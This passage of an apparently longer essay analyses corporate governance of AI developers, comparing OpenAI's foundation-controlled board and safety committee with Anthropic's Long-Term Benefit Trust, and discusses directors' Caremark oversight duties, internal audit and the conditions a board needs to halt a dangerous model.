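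OpenAI's other shareholders cannot elect directors, so a bidder could not take control by buying their shares. However, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that companies like OpenAI guarded against shareholders but not against the employees and technology suppliers they paid in equity. These "superstakeholders" had the same interest in profit as shareholders and much more power. An ordinary shareholder can only sell, whereas OpenAI's researchers could leave and Microsoft could stop supplying computing power. The employees' stakes were also growing fast. A share sale in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

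The theory fits November 2023 well, although the chapter presents its account of the crisis as speculative. It fits 2026 less well, because OpenAI lost money by pausing training and shelving a model, yet there was no staff revolt on the scale of 2023. Employees may tolerate a pause after an attack that embarrassed the company but still resist a long one based on a forecast.

In a Harvard Business Review article published a few weeks after the crisis, *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), law professor Roberto Tallarita thought good corporate governance could help during a transitional phase but could not replace government in the long run. According to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he argued that if AI became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug".

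Tallarita's warning about timing holds if the board first hears of the danger when the system is already out of control. A board that learns of worrying test results months earlier can stop the training while stopping is still easy, so the warning is partly an argument for informing directors earlier. His more general point is harder to answer, because a board can stop only its own company.

### Charities and foundations as owners

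The nonprofit law scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz took the charity's legal control of OpenAI seriously. Two of them argued in *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* that the law lets a charity abandon its purpose only in extraordinary circumstances, which OpenAI did not face. On that view, OpenAI's directors may not abandon the mission just because they decide it has become too expensive.

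A charity's directors have no shareholders to hold them to their duties, and Aprill, Loui and Horwitz concluded in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that it was "imperative that some government authority remain alert". Their argument implies that nonprofit control is only as strong as the state's willingness to enforce it. Tallarita has argued that state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police such duties adequately. California and Delaware did more than he might have expected when they negotiated OpenAI's safety terms in 2025, but enforcing those terms over the years will take staff who can keep up with the technology.

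Eldar and Orberg (2026) note that companies under nonprofit control often do well commercially. The best-known example is Novo Nordisk, a Danish drugmaker controlled by a foundation. Novo Nordisk differs from OpenAI in two important ways, although OpenAI's supporters could cite it as evidence that the model works.

- **Separate boards.** The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a fully independent board, according to critics cited in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also run the company it is supposed to control. Research on foundation-owned companies, which *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes, suggests that some separation helps to keep a profit motive from taking over.
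- **A mission that profit serves.** As Fried and Reiter point out, the Danish foundation pays for medical research out of the company's profits, so it and the investors mostly want the same thing. The OpenAI Foundation may have to stop a profitable product because it is dangerous.

Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can own a successful company for a long time, but it is little evidence of whether a foundation would give up much of its income to prevent a harm that might never happen.

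### Guardians who do too much

Most critics worry that OpenAI's directors will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter think the directors may also do too much, which may defeat their own purpose.

Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that chose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission". The board and Unilever settled their disagreements privately for about twenty years. In July 2021, the directors announced over Unilever's objections that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, and the dispute cost Unilever billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls, which was the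 opposite of what the directors wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors nearly wiped out the investors, Altman came back, and the researchers with the strongest reputations for caution later left, some of them to found competitors. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the two scholars admit that they can't be sure safety was the reason for the dismissal. If the directors acted over Altman's candour, as they said, OpenAI is an example of directors handling a dismissal badly, and the scholars are left with one clear case of guardians defeating their own mission. (Fried also disclosed that he had been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

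The scholars doubt that OpenAI's directors will cause another such crisis soon. The new directors presumably got their seats partly because people expected them to behave differently from the old ones. Competitors have caught up, so holding back OpenAI alone would protect the public less, and engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere. The scholars expect the risk to grow over the decades as new people join the board, but for now these pressures push the directors towards doing too little.

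### The legal duty to monitor

Delaware law requires directors to make a good-faith effort to find out about serious problems in their company. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a health-care company accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Directors can breach it by completely failing to set up a system that reports problems to them, or by setting one up and knowingly ignoring its reports.

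For years, directors' duty of oversight had little practical effect. Then, in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a stockholder sued the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker. Listeria had contaminated its products, three people had died, and in 2015 the company had recalled everything it sold. According to the complaint, the board had no committee on food safety, no regular time for discussing it and no rule that managers had to report on it. Managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but the board's minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard of them.

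The directors answered that Blue Bell followed food regulations and that managers regularly briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to try to monitor it themselves.

Two years later, Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing, whose 737 MAX had crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the directors did not discuss it regularly, and that they had treated the first crash mainly as a public-relations problem. The court let both kinds of Caremark claim go ahead, and the case settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

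Neither court found that the directors had actually broken the law. Each assumed that the stockholders' allegations were true and decided that the case could continue. But the two decisions give a fairly clear idea of what a court would look for at an AI developer, where the safety of the models is surely mission critical:

- a committee, or the whole board, with responsibility for model safety
- regular time to discuss it
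- a rule on which test results, incidents and warnings managers must bring to the directors
- minutes that record what the directors learned and decided
- a real response when a serious warning arrives

OpenAI has the committee, and it promised in 2024 to send the members regular technical reports. It is less certain that serious safety concerns must go to the directors. OpenAI has published no list of events that must be reported to them, and its Compliance staff decide whether an employee's safety concern reaches the SSC. Two employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. If no director heard about it, this would uncomfortably resemble Blue Bell, where warnings also reached managers but not the board.

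A lawsuit over the attack would probably still fail, because Caremark requires only that directors make an honest effort. Having a committee that receives regular reports counts as an effort, even if the reports missed something important. The directors would be more exposed if they had ignored the attack once they knew about it, but on the public evidence they did not, since the SSC oversaw an investigation and OpenAI paused some of its training.

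### Why such claims rarely succeed

A stockholder has to show bad faith, which is much harder than showing that the directors were careless or wrong. She usually has to show this with specific facts before she can question witnesses, so she depends on whatever minutes and board papers she can get from the company. She also has to persuade the court that the directors cannot fairly decide whether the company should sue.

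Courts are more willing to enforce a board's duty to monitor legal compliance than to second-guess how much business risk the company took. Blue Bell and Boeing operated under detailed safety regulations. AI developers have had far fewer, although the new Californian and European rules give directors more law to monitor. Better regulation would therefore strengthen the Caremark duty.

A stockholder with a small stake in OpenAI's PBC could probably bring a Caremark claim. The 2 percent threshold for suits over how the PBC's directors balance profit against the mission probably does not apply, because a Caremark claim is about monitoring. The PBC's charter also shields directors from paying damages for careless decisions, but Delaware law does not let that shield cover bad faith. Any damages would go to the company, and the court would base them on the company's loss, even if the harm to everyone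 else were much greater.

An attorney general could accuse the OpenAI Foundation's directors of failing to monitor the public benefit corporation. But OpenAI's written promises about the Safety and Security Committee would probably be easier to enforce, because the state would not have to prove what the directors were thinking.

Legal scholars disagree about how much corporate law can do to govern AI. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, argues that it already regulates AI, and points out that Elon Musk took his dispute with Altman to court under corporate law instead of to Congress. Musk lost the case. Leo Strine (2025), the judge who wrote the *Marchand* opinion, considers how companies could adapt their internal governance to AI, but also devotes part of his article to "the enduring importance of external regulation". This fits the limits of directors' duty of oversight,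 which penalizes directors who never tried to monitor risks, usually after the damage is done, and does little when directors monitored carefully but made a bad decision.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, is also a public benefit corporation, but it assigns the job of guarding its mission to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who are separate from its board. The trust can have up to five trustees, who serve one-year terms, and it had three in January 2026. Anthropic picked the first trustees, who included Paul Christiano, now a member of OpenAI's SSC. Since then, the trustees have chosen their own successors after consulting the company.

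The table compares the two designs, using Fried and Reiter's account of Anthropic in spring 2026.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the guardians? | The Foundation's directors choose their successors | The trustees choose their successors |
| Whom do the guardians appoint? | All the PBC's directors, so far from among themselves | Four of the seven directors, none of them a trustee |
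| Can the guardians stop a release themselves? | Yes, through the SSC | No known power; they can replace the directors they appointed |
| Do they have a financial stake? | The Foundation owns stock and a warrant | The Trust's shares pay nothing |
| Who can override them? | No investor, though the attorneys general can sue | A large enough majority of stockholders |

Anthropic's design is better on independence. The trustees appoint directors but don't sit on the board themselves, and they gain nothing if the company's value rises. But they appointed Daniela Amodei, a co-founder, to one of the four seats they fill, so a director chosen by the Trust is not necessarily an outsider.

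The Trust's appointees also have less control than their four of seven seats suggest. Under the company's charter, some decisions may need either the consent of a director chosen by investors or at least 61 percent of the board's votes. Four of seven is 57 percent, so the appointees would need one more vote. The agreement that lists these decisions is not public. The rule would limit their power to change the company's course more than their power to block others' proposals, and blocking matters more for safety.

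The greatest difference is the "kill switch", which lets a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent and presumably remove them. Anthropic has not disclosed the required majority, which is supposed to rise over time. Fried and Reiter like the kill switch because it should deter the trustees from behaving as Ben & Jerry's directors did, but they doubt that investors would use it if humanity were really in danger.

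That is reassuring only if investors can recognize the danger. The hardest case for any guardian is a risk that she believes in but the investors don't, and Anthropic's stockholders could then remove her. The stockholders may also change. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A listing would probably dilute the founders' shares, which could otherwise help block the switch.

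Enforcement against the trustees also has a gap. Stockholders with a large enough stake can sue them, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that stockholders are unlikely to sue over a decision that is unsafe and profitable. The attorneys general who oversee OpenAI do have a reason to sue over such a decision.

Neither design removes competitive pressure. In February 2026, with the Trust in place, Anthropic relaxed its policy of pausing work on potentially dangerous models, saying it would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. Fried and Reiter attribute the change to competition.

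### Ways to make a board more effective

**Internal audit.** Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) proposes that AI developers set up internal audit teams, which banks and other large companies already have. Such a team works inside the company but reports to the board instead of to management. It checks whether the company's controls work, which is a different job from running the tests. At OpenAI, an internal audit team might have noticed that the GPT-4 test in India had gone ahead without its review, and told the directors. It could also receive reports from employees who don't trust their managers.

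Schuett acknowledged that audits slow people down, that managers can win the auditors over, and that auditors must be skilled enough to recognize a weak practice. OpenAI could reduce the second risk by letting the SSC hire, pay and dismiss the head of the audit team.

Toner has called for "AI auditors" so that companies "aren't just grading their own homework", according to OODA Loop. Outside auditors have less to fear from a chief executive, but their value depends on who hires them and what they may see and publish. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share about the Hugging Face attack. If the SSC hired the auditors, it could at least insist on reading an unredacted report.

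President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It also covers an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). OpenAI already had a committee, so for OpenAI the auditor is the more important promise. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, which leaves it open to Toner and McCauley's objection. But it covers several competitors at once. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two companies achieve little, because the others will take up whatever the guarded companies abandon.

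A useful independence rule for OpenAI's directors would cover other ties as well as stock, because a director who owns no shares can still run a company that buys from OpenAI, or sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC. Employees' financial stakes matter too, since the 2023 revolt came from staff. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests linking employees' shares to safety, so that an engineer might receive 1,200 shares after three years without a serious accident, but only 600 if there had been one. Whoever measured safety would then control many people's pay, which is why the chapter recommends an outside referee. Three years is also too short if the danger is decades away. The scheme might discourage reporting, because employees would lose money by disclosing an accident that nobody else had noticed.

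OpenAI could disclose each release that the SSC stopped or delayed, not just annual totals. A chief executive would find it harder to punish committee members for a decision the public knew about. But directors might hesitate to delay a model if every delay made headlines and upset investors. Publishing the decisions six months or a year later would avoid most of that problem and still let people judge the committee.

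### Conditions for credible oversight

Both sides of the argument point to much the same requirements. For each one, the table gives a test that an outsider could apply, at least in principle.

| Condition | What the directors need | Evidence that they have it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Test results, incidents and warnings that managers cannot filter | A published list of what must go to the committee, and an audit team that reports to it |
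| Expertise | Members and staff who can recognize a weak test | Named technical staff who work only for the committee |
| Independence | No job, stock, customer tie or second board seat that a delay would hurt | Disclosed interests, and a rule on when members step aside |
| Time to act | Notice before a risky step, including training and internal use | A minimum waiting period, or a rule that silence means no |
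| Power to survive retaliation | A way to keep the company running if the chief executive or staff resist | Protection against removal, and a successor ready to take over |
| Visibility | A record that others can check | Regular reports on reviews, delays and vetoes |

Visibility mainly helps other people judge the directors. The directors' ability to stop a dangerous model depends on the first five conditions all holding at once. If, for illustration, each had an independent 90 percent chance of holding in a crisis, all five would hold only about 59 percent of the time. In reality the conditions are connected, since a director who fears retaliation may also avoid asking for information, but the example shows how a board that looks good on every condition can still be unreliable.

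A company can arrange most of these conditions by itself. The exception is surviving retaliation, which also depends on what employees, investors and suppliers can do elsewhere. If the law imposed the same safety limits on every developer, OpenAI's staff could not build a model that the board had stopped for safety reasons by moving to a company like Microsoft. The directors would then have less to fear from a threat to leave.
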